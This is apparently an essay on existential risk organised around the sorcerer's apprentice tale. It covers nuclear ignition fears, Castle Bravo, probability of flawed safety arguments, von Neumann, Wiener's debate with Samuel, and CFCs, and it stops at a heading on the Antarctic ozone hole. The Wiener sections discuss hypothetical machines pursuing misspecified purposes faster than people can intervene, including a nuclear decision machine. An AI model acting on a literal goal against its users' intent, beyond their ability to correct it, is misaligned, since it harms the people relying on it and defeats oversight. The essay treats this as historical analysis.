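# Existential risk and the sorcerer's apprentice: the idea that humanity's own technology is the main danger

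## The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice and the terms of the debate

Existential risks are threats that could end the human species or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Researchers have studied them as a group since about 2000, and many think the gravest come from technology that people build for reasons that seem good at the time and then cannot control, such as weapons, engineered organisms and machines. Writers often illustrate this worry with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a young man who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop.

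### The tale and its versions

The best-known version is Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling*, in which the apprentice narrates the disaster as it unfolds. The old sorcerer has gone out, and the apprentice, who has noted his words and methods, wants to work wonders too. He orders a broom to stand on two legs and fetch water from the river for a bath. The broom fills the tub and then every basin. The apprentice tells it to stop, but he has forgotten the word that would turn it back into an ordinary broom. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and carry water. When the hall and steps are flooded, he calls for his master, who comes in, sends the brooms back to their corner and says that only the old master may call them up as spirits.

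The plot goes back to *Philopseudes sive incredulus* (translated 1905), a satire by the Greek writer Lucian of Samosata. Philip Harland (2022), in *Egyptian wisdom*, dates it to about the 160s CE and suggests that it spoofs tales of travel in search of foreign wisdom. In it, a philosopher named Eucrates boasts about his youth in Egypt. His companion there, a holy man named Pancrates, could turn a broom or a pestle into a servant but would not share the spell. Eucrates hid, overheard its three syllables and tried them on a pestle the next day, with the same flood and the same useless axe. Pancrates undid the magic and then left him for good. When a guest asks whether he can still do the trick, Eucrates admits that he can make a water-carrier but not turn it back. Lucian's sceptic, Tychiades, believes none of this and complains that such stories will make the boys in the room fearful.

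Paul Dukas turned Goethe's ballad into an orchestral piece in 1897, and Walt Disney used the music in the animated film *Fantasia* (1940), with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. According to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *Fantasia in Eight Parts*, the apprentice is tired of repetitive labour, automates his chores using his master's hat, and falls asleep.

The failure therefore has a different cause in each version of the tale. Eucrates never learns the stopping spell, Goethe's apprentice forgets it, and Mickey stops watching. A machine built without an off switch, an operator who cannot recall the procedure and a supervisor asleep at the desk are likewise different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

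Later writers draw on five elements of the story:

1. The helper is stronger or faster than the person using it.
2. It carries out the order literally. Goethe's apprentice asks for water to fill the bath and names no limit.
3. The user knows no command that will stop it.
4. The obvious remedy, the axe, makes things worse.
5. A master returns and puts everything right.

Goethe's apprentice calls the broom spiteful and a creature from hell, but it has no malice and only does what he told it to do. That made the story useful to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, when he wrote about automatic machines. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that the fable blames one foolish individual for what large numbers of people do together.

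The fifth element fits human extinction badly because nobody would be left to play the master's part. After an ordinary disaster, rescuers arrive from the next town, other countries send food, and the surviving engineers rewrite the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the examples of Chernobyl, Bhopal, earthquakes and epidemics, hazards that people have met many times and learned to manage by trial and error. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so people have to take precautions beforehand, against dangers that no one has yet seen. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had already left the rescuing master out of the story in 1848. *The Communist Manifesto* compared bourgeois society to the sorcerer himself, unable to control the powers he has called up.

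Still, the flood in the tale takes time to rise, and *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) likewise divides the path to extinction into three phases, in which a catastrophe starts, grows to global scale and finally reaches everyone. People can try to prevent the start, respond before the damage spreads, or make sure that some of them could survive the worst. The lack of a master to rescue humanity matters only if all these defences fail. The scheme also suggests that the difference between an accident and an attack should matter most for prevention. Preventing a virus from escaping takes different measures from preventing someone from releasing it, but once it is spreading, hospitals and vaccine makers face much the same job in either case (though an attacker might release it in several cities at once).

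### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale that humanity might survive and recover from. The term has no sharp lower boundary, and some writers use it more broadly, to include existential risks as the most extreme cases. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, was a global catastrophe but far from an existential one. Bostrom also classes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as non-existential, since humanity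 could eventually recover from either, though he says explicitly that this would not make them acceptable.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors, borrowing from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. A constant population of one billion, with each person living about a century, would add up to 10^16 lives over that time. Anyone who gives little weight to people who might never be born will see less difference between the two wars, though the second would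 still kill everyone now alive.

The definition is also not completely clear, according to Greaves (2023) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She asks, among other things, whether to define an existential catastrophe by how events turn out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves civilisation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery, and it recovers. There was no existential catastrophe if we judge by the outcome, but there arguably was one if we judge by the prospects just after the war.

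### Merton on consequences nobody planned

The idea of unintended consequences has a separate history in sociology. Robert Merton, then a young sociologist at Harvard, published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* in 1936. Adriana Mica writes in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015) that scholars almost unanimously credit Merton's paper with launching the sociological debate on the subject. Merton asked why people who act with a purpose so often fail to foresee what follows, and he gave five causes.

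Merton's first cause is ignorance. People act without the knowledge they would need to predict the result. Some of that ignorance is incurable because the situation is too complex, and learning more takes time and effort that people need for other things. The second cause is error, when people misjudge what they could have known, typically by assuming that whatever worked before will work again in changed conditions. The third, which Merton called "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so badly that one ignores any other consequences. The fourth is basic values, when people do what their principles demand without considering the consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber: Protestant discipline and thrift produced wealth, which then wore away the discipline.

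The last cause is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast growing misery for workers, his forecast helped spur them to organise, and organised labour made the forecast less true. Similarly, if people heed a warning of extinction and the disaster never comes, the warning may look foolish.

Goethe's apprentice fits two of these headings. He makes an error in assuming that what works for his master will work for him, and he uses the magic because he wants a bath.

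Merton added two cautions that are relevant to disputes about technological risk. Unforeseen effects are not necessarily bad, and it is hard to establish afterwards what people intended, because they change their account of their motives, like a rider who falls off his horse and claims he was simply dismounting.

Merton's title has the word "unanticipated", which many later writers treat as if it meant "unintended". But a harm can be anticipated and still unintended, as when somebody foresees it, does not want it, and goes ahead anyway. A debate about existential risk needs a broad sense of "unintended consequence" that covers any effect the actor did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A common test in ethics is to ask whether the actor's plan would have failed if the effect had not occurred. Engine noise is unintended by this test, because an airline's flights would succeed without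 it. A bomber's plan would fail if the bomb hurt nobody, so that harm is intended.

The distinction matters in practice because more research may help with effects that nobody foresaw, but it will do much less about those that everybody foresaw and somebody profited from. In those cases, the problem is who bears the harm and who makes the decisions.

### Four cases

An accident is a sudden harmful event that nobody involved wanted. A deliberate attack, or misuse, is the use of a technology to cause harm. Accidents are one kind of unintended consequence, and many other kinds develop too slowly to be called accidents.

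If a researcher studying a virus catches it and carries it home, the laboratory leak is an accident because nobody wanted it. Whether anyone foresaw it depends on how specifically we describe it. Laboratories have airlocks and filters because people know leaks can happen, but no one expected this leak on this day.

Climate change is unintended, but it is not an accident. People burn coal and oil for heat, power and transport, and do not want the warming that results. Nobody expected it in 1800, but everyone in the industry has now heard of it. It fits what Merton called immediacy of interest, in which people want the immediate result of an action so much that they disregard its later effects. Bostrom classed moderate warming as a risk that humanity could endure, so on his scheme it is at most a global catastrophic risk.

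A war begun by a false alarm is harder to classify as accidental or deliberate. Suppose a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles, and a president believes it and orders a launch. The launch is deliberate and meant to destroy, but the president was trying to respond to a war that had apparently begun, not to start one. Bostrom concedes that the line between accidental and deliberate can blur in this way. Governments that keep large arsenals on hair-trigger alert run a significant risk of accidental war, and a state may even deliberately make its own controls risky to threaten its rivals.

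The terrorist attack that kills far more people than planned has the opposite mixture. If a group releases a virus to terrorise one city and the virus spreads worldwide, the release is an attack but the global pandemic is an unintended consequence.

How these two mixed cases are classified can change the outcome of the argument. Very few people want everybody dead, themselves included. If a catastrophe counts as deliberate only when someone intended its full extent, then almost every route to extinction is unintended, and the claim that unintended consequences are the greater danger is true almost by definition. A more useful rule is to ask whether whoever caused the event that started the catastrophe was trying to do harm. By that rule, the false alarm counts as an accident and the runaway virus as an attack. The rule is a convention, and someone who thinks the decision to launch matters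 more than the radar fault could reasonably count the war as an attack. The choice matters because nuclear war is among the largest items on most lists of such dangers.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Two different claims shelter under the image of the apprentice.

**The weak claim** is that the greatest risks to humanity's survival come from human technology. The usual argument starts from the fact that humans have survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one of these ends the species in any given century is probably small. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1%, it would have been about 13%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure but only weak evidence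 against the lower one. The record also makes the risk look somewhat lower than it is, because only a species that survived can look back on it. But Bostrom adds that direct study of impacts, eruptions and similar hazards also points to a very low risk.

No such record exists for new technologies. Bostrom concludes that the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and that most of the biggest risks seem to be linked to possible future breakthroughs. The lack of a record is a reason to doubt that new technologies are safe, but it does not by itself show that the danger is high, so the weak claim also needs evidence about particular technologies.

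**The strong claim** is that, among these technological risks, unintended consequences are a greater danger than deliberate attack. For extinction, the greater danger is simply the more probable one, since every outcome is equally final. For lesser catastrophes, the number of deaths also matters.

The strong claim does not follow from the weak one. A doomsday virus made by a terrorist is as much a product of human technology as one that escapes from a freezer by accident. Bostrom writes of the growing consequences of human power, "intended and unintended", without saying which are worse. He judged a deliberate act to be the most probable entry in his 2002 list of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct.

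## Atomic bombs and automatic machines, 1942 to 1964

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that might spread around the Earth. Atomic nuclei would fuse and release heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, whereas in ordinary burning a fuel combines with oxygen (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes Teller's idea as apparently the first scientific concern that nuclear weapons might end humanity, and adds that scientists quickly dismissed it.

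Some dismissed it faster than others. The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the idea at once. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, reportedly said that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind", a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. (The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, so the wording may not be exact.)

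Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. Hackaday dates the findings to about six months before the first bomb test, which was Trinity in July 1945, while Inside Science dates the report to 1946. The surviving copy is stamped 1946, so the written version probably came too late to inform the decision to test, even if the physicists had done the essential calculations earlier.

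They reasoned that a bomb heats a ball of air until its nitrogen nuclei move fast enough to react when they collide. Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up most of the air, and oxygen nuclei are more stable and yield much less energy. For the reaction to spread, each new region of air must gain more energy from its own reactions than it loses. It loses energy mainly when hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off radiation as they swerve past other nuclei. The radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out no matter how hot the bomb first makes the air.

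The three physicists therefore calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor. The fire goes out if this ratio is above 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They gave the nuclei a target area of 2 barns (a unit of area for nuclear collisions), although experiments with neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most dangerous figure they considered, and that the energy stayed where it would do most to sustain the reaction.

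Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and they called it disquieting that the safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

Two other points reassured them. First, a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, because too many of the fast particles would escape from a smaller ball. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 kilograms of material, with all the energy going into the air, which was far beyond any bomb then under consideration. Second, as a ball of hot air grows, the escaping radiation collides with more hot electrons and carries off more of their energy, which helps to quench the reaction.

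Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they thought the air might conceivably burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They also thought a hydrogen bomb, then only an idea, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would go into radiation. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They considered further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

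Later accounts are more definite. Inside Science says a nuclear bomb cannot create the necessary conditions, and decades of open-air tests have given no reason to doubt this. But "quickly dismissed" describes Bethe's reaction better than it does the written report, whose three authors gave a confident answer and asked someone to check it.

If the atmosphere had caught fire, it would have been an accident at Trinity but an attack at Hiroshima, judging by whether the people who set off the bomb meant harm. The same precaution applies in both cases, which is to calculate correctly beforehand whether the bomb could ignite the air.

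### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos got an important calculation wrong nine years after Trinity. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test to show how experts can get a calculation wrong even when they know the stakes are high.

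The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses and releases energy. The designers relied on this reaction and treated the other form, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons of the explosion broke up lithium-7 and produced tritium from it too, so the bomb held much more usable fuel than they had expected. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the explosion's energy to the lithium-7.

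Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and irradiated the crew so badly that one man died, which caused an international incident.

Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory, but they applied it to a picture of the bomb that left out something important. Bravo's designers were among the best in the world at their work, so their error does not fit a reading of Goethe's ballad as a warning about amateurs like its ignorant and careless apprentice.

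Bravo's yield was between about two and four times the prediction, an error larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the ignition report. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Bravo's designers were making their best estimate, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made a series of pessimistic assumptions and still found a margin of 1.6. An error like Bravo's would have reduced that margin only after cancelling out the pessimism. The three physicists could still have made the same kind of mistake, though, by leaving out a reaction. Exaggerating the reactions they included gave some protection against this, but nobody can say how much.

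### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The chance that matters to everyone else also has to allow for a mistake in the argument:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

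The vertical bar means "given that". The formula is a standard rule of probability, but people tend to overlook how large the second half can be when the first half is tiny.

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues chose these numbers for convenience.

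- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, they would hardly change the total, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

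Ord and colleagues support the figure of one in a thousand with a study of retractions in biomedical journals. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but the estimated rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones, and a retracted paper is not the same as a failed safety argument, but many flawed papers never get retracted.

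The mistake can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody then knew that radioactive decay adds heat, and checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error. In the Bravo test, the model was wrong. The arithmetic was wrong in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

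The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest number to estimate. If we replaced their one in a thousand with one in a billion, the total would stay at about the original one in a billion. An error in the ignition report, for instance, would have meant that the air could burn only if it had understated the danger by enough to outweigh the report's deliberate exaggerations. So the formula shows where a very low estimate is vulnerable, but it does not supply a better one.

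One worry is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, so the two remote possibilities cancel. The extra caution therefore belongs to cases with a plausible mechanism. Atmospheric ignition was one, because fusion releases energy and a bomb heats the air.

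They applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole planet. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York gave a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on an argument with about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than 2 in a billion. The machine had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected limit was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the analysis had apparently reached the right conclusion despite the flaw.

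The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for the later Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that probability, the first half of the formula is effectively zero, and any remaining risk is in the second half.

The best remedy that Ord and colleagues offer is a second argument that does not depend on the first, so that if one fails, the other may hold. The ignition report partly did this. It argued that the reaction would lose energy, that no bomb could heat enough air, and that a larger ball of hot air would cool faster. But the same three people made all these arguments from the same physics, so a single misunderstanding could have undermined several of them. A separate team assigned to prove that the air would burn might have been more useful than a more precise calculation.

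### Von Neumann on a world too small for its technology

Teller's question concerned a single explosion. A year after Bravo, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the danger came from technological progress as a whole. He had worked on the atomic bomb and was now a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine published the essay in a series about what America would be like in 1980. According to The Free Press, the series was called "The Fabulous Future", most of it was as optimistic as its title, and the other contributors included Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren.

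Von Neumann thought that technology had outgrown the space in which people use it. In earlier centuries, as machines became faster and more powerful, their users could spread the effects over wider markets, more land and bigger states. They were now running out of room, because the effects had begun to reach the size of the Earth. He called the environment for technology "undersized and underorganized", because the planet does not grow and because separate, unstable nations governed activities whose effects crossed all their borders.

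Expansion always did harm, because people already lived in many of the places into which industrial countries expanded. But it let those countries postpone a problem that becomes unavoidable once the planet is full.

Besides weapons, he discussed nuclear energy, automation and deliberate climate control, all of which he expected to be useful. A country that learned to warm a cold region might improve its harvests and damage a neighbour's, and the same knowledge could serve as a weapon. He saw no general way to separate helpful techniques from harmful ones, because they rest on the same science and often use the same equipment, so he had little faith in banning dangerous technologies.

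Instead, he said people would have to rely on day-to-day measures, a long sequence of "small, correct decisions". He offered no complete recipe and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Von Neumann's remedy, a long sequence of correct decisions, is hard to keep up if any one mistake can be final. If each year carried a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through a century would be about 37%. Von Neumann gave no such figure, but his remedy works in the long run only if the yearly risk falls. That may happen if people get better at these decisions with practice, or build institutions that catch mistakes before they become final.

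Some of his forecasts were poor, such as that energy might become practically free within a few decades. But his general diagnosis doesn't depend on that forecast, and it strongly supports the weak claim, that the gravest dangers come from human technology. It gives very little support to the strong claim, because he treated war and unwanted side effects as products of the same mismatch between powerful tools and a crowded, divided planet, and did not rank one above the other.

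### Wiener's argument about purposes

Norbert Wiener considered the narrower problem of what happens when someone gives an order to a fast machine. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he drafted an article for *The New York Times* in 1949 warning that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked. The newspaper never ran it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which he adapted from a lecture and published in *Science*, is the fullest short version of the argument. He extended it in his 1964 book, *God & Golem, Inc.*

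By then automation was in practical use. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). Hong treats Wiener's article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines, at a time when the public also feared automated nuclear war.

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing and step in.
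2. It pursues the purpose that people gave it, which may differ from the purpose they had in mind.
3. If nobody can step in, nothing will correct the difference before the damage is done.
4. So people must get the purpose right before they start the machine.

Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he thought they might not do so in time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even if he can explain the crash afterwards. Wiener's example from computing was a program that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board by examining past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had written the method of adjustment but could no longer predict which moves it would lead to.

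An off switch does not solve this by itself. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which the muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over despite having the strength to stand. Similarly, a machine's owner may be able to turn it off but not know when to do so. Wiener also used the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the right charm if he had needed to search his master's library for it.

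Wiener's most illustrated claim was that machines take orders literally. In one example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he has six months of unsaleable bottles by the time he learns that he should have stopped. The plant isn't especially fast, but it produces bottles faster than the owner learns that they aren't selling. "Faster than people can intervene" therefore has to mean faster than they can find out and act.

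The worst case was a machine that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on war games and define what counted as winning. If their definition left out something the country cared about, Wiener warned, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. He later told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had fought a war with atomic weapons on both sides. He wanted machines that would predict what would happen if people pushed the button and, above all, show them when not to push it.

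In the 1964 book, Wiener preferred W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" to the story of the apprentice because no master comes home to put things right. In Jacobs's story, a couple acquire a charm that grants wishes, and they wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the son has died in an accident and offers £200 in compensation. They wish their son back, hear knocking in the night, and use the last wish to make whatever is outside go away.

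The stories also differ in a way that Wiener didn't dwell on. The apprentice has a reasonable goal but cannot stop the broom once it has met that goal. The paw gives the couple exactly £200 and then stops, but it gets the money in a way they would never have accepted. A stop button would have saved the apprentice but not the son, who was dead before his parents knew that the wish had begun to work. So the second premise can lead to disaster even when a machine finishes its job and switches itself off.

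Wiener also explained why ordinary life is usually more forgiving. We pursue most goals in stages, check how things are going, and turn back if we dislike what we see. We can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He also thought that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly", because people with foolish aims often lacked the means to carry them out.

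Wiener had an answer for engineers who trusted fail-safe devices. A pump that drains when it breaks is better than one that explodes, and where people understand a danger they should design for it. But engineers can only make something fail harmlessly if they know how it might fail. Against a remote danger that might end the human race, and that nobody had yet recognised, Wiener considered such devices perhaps necessary but certainly not sufficient. Bravo had shown the same problem, since its designers had left out the reaction that caused the trouble.

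How strong is the argument? The first and second premises seem to me hard to deny as possibilities, and the examples are good ones.

The conclusion is more fragile, because it depends on people being unable to intervene. If they can watch a machine, pause it and change its instructions, they may start with an imperfect purpose and improve it as they go, as they do with most tools. Wiener knew this, which is why he wanted the handle in the car. His own remarks about the limits of foresight show why designers can't foresee everything, so his advice works better as a reason to keep people able to intervene than as a demand for complete foresight.

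The scale of the harm also depends on what the machine controls. Too many bottles ruin one business. Wiener's argument reaches the survival of nations, or of humanity, only when he connects the machine to nuclear weapons. (Warning systems did later raise false alarms of nuclear attack, though people still stood between the alarm and the launch.)

Wiener did not think a badly chosen purpose was always an innocent mistake. He noted that generals, missile companies and others had reasons to prefer war games that played down the damage, and that officials might hand a terrible decision to a machine to avoid feeling responsible for it. In such cases the harm is still unintended, but somebody had an interest in not looking at it too closely, a pattern similar to one Merton described.

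Later researchers treated the problem of specifying purposes more formally. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks from AI, lists Wiener's 1960 article among the early scientific warnings.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

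Samuel's argument is a good reply to one of Wiener's points. Besides the literal-minded broom, Wiener had used the image of a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his less intelligent Roman master, and had argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. That image suggests a machine with aims of its own, so Samuel was entitled to ask where the aims would come from.

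Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about purposes, which does not require the machine to have a will. The broom has no will, and neither does the bottle factory. That is part of the trouble with the factory, since nothing in it would object to making bottles that nobody wants. Samuel's own account also allows for the problem, because if a machine derives subsidiary intentions by rule from the one its programmer gave it, a mistake in the original intention will carry over into the rest.

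Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel's statement is true about what causes a machine's behaviour, while Wiener was talking about what its makers can predict. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator has put in everything needed for the answer but doesn't know it until it appears. Samuel had put into his program a method for improving at checkers, and in that sense he had put in every move it made. But he had not foreseen the moves, or the program could not have beaten him.

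Samuel's point about means is better. The monkey's paw can obtain £200 by any means, including killing a man. A programmer in 1960 generally had to spell out how a machine was to do its job, so the machine could not arrive at a murderous method that nobody had supplied. This made many of Wiener's fables less apt for the machines of the day. But the protection weakens as programmers leave more of the method to learning, and learning machines were the ones that worried Wiener.

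Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He could point to the good that computers had done, and to Wiener's mistakes in expecting automatic factories too soon and underestimating what computers would do with information. But the absence of a catastrophe by 1981 was a limited test of an argument about machines that people cannot interrupt, because people could still interrupt most of the machines they had.

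Despite their quarrel, Samuel and Wiener both held people responsible for what machines did. Samuel objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" and approvingly quoted Wiener, who had written in 1952 that the danger of machines was merely that they embodied human stupidity. Wiener still held that view in 1964, when U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines might declare war and doom mankind. He replied, "If we let them." Samuel took human responsibility as a reason to stop worrying about the machines, but Wiener worried because the people giving the orders were no wiser than before and the machines would carry out those orders.

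## Industrial by-products and system accidents, 1962 to 1999

In the 1950s, scientists who feared for humanity's survival worried mostly about weapons and machines that might control them. Over the next three decades, they also began to worry about everyday products such as spray cans and refrigerators. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace part of this concern to books on soil erosion, pollution and population growth published soon after the Second World War. They describe these books as dripping with racial prejudice. *Silent Spring* (1962), by the American biologist Rachel Carson, drew wide public attention to pesticides.

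One of Carson's cases was Clear Lake in California, where the authorities used the insecticide DDD against gnats that annoyed anglers. They judged the dose by its concentration in the water, about one part in 50 million, which seemed too low to hurt anything larger than a gnat. But plankton absorbed the chemical, fish ate the plankton and grebes ate the fish, and at each step it built up in the animals' fat. Grebes died in large numbers, and their fat contained 1,600 parts per million, about 80,000 times the concentration in the water.

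### Why CFCs seemed safe

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a household. In the late 1920s Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley, with whom he had already developed leaded petrol, to find a better gas. Kettering recalled in *Twice in a Lifetime* that it had to be non-inflammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and inexpensive.

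Midgley found it in the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are simple carbon compounds with chlorine and fluorine atoms in place of hydrogen. The chemist Mario Molina said at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that this substitution made them very stable and nontoxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties at a chemists' meeting in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

CFCs fully met their specification, which covered how the gas would behave in a kitchen but not after it escaped. Wiener's factory owner made a similar omission when he asked for bottles without mentioning customers. Nobody was careless by the standards of 1930. CFCs replaced gases that had killed people, and the stability that made them safe indoors later let them reach the ozone layer intact.

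### Molina and Rowland's mechanism

By 1972 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs, largely for spray cans and refrigeration. Molina and his colleague Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where these gases went. Measurements suggested that the amount in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so nothing near the ground was removing them.

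In 1974 they proposed the following sequence:

1. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air passes through them without breaking them up. They mix slowly upwards.
2. At about 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, which the air above has not yet filtered out. It knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
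3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Together, the last two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react with more ozone, so a trace of chlorine can destroy a large amount of it. The chain stops temporarily if the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release the chlorine again. The chain ends permanently only when the chlorine compounds drift down to the lower atmosphere, which removes them.

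Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Even if production stopped growing, concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They also warned that because CFCs rise slowly, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people first noticed it.

After 1974 the harm was foreseeable. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the use of CFCs in cooling, foams and solvents kept growing. In Merton's terms, the cause of the harm had shifted from ignorance towards immediate interest.

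### The hole over Antarctica

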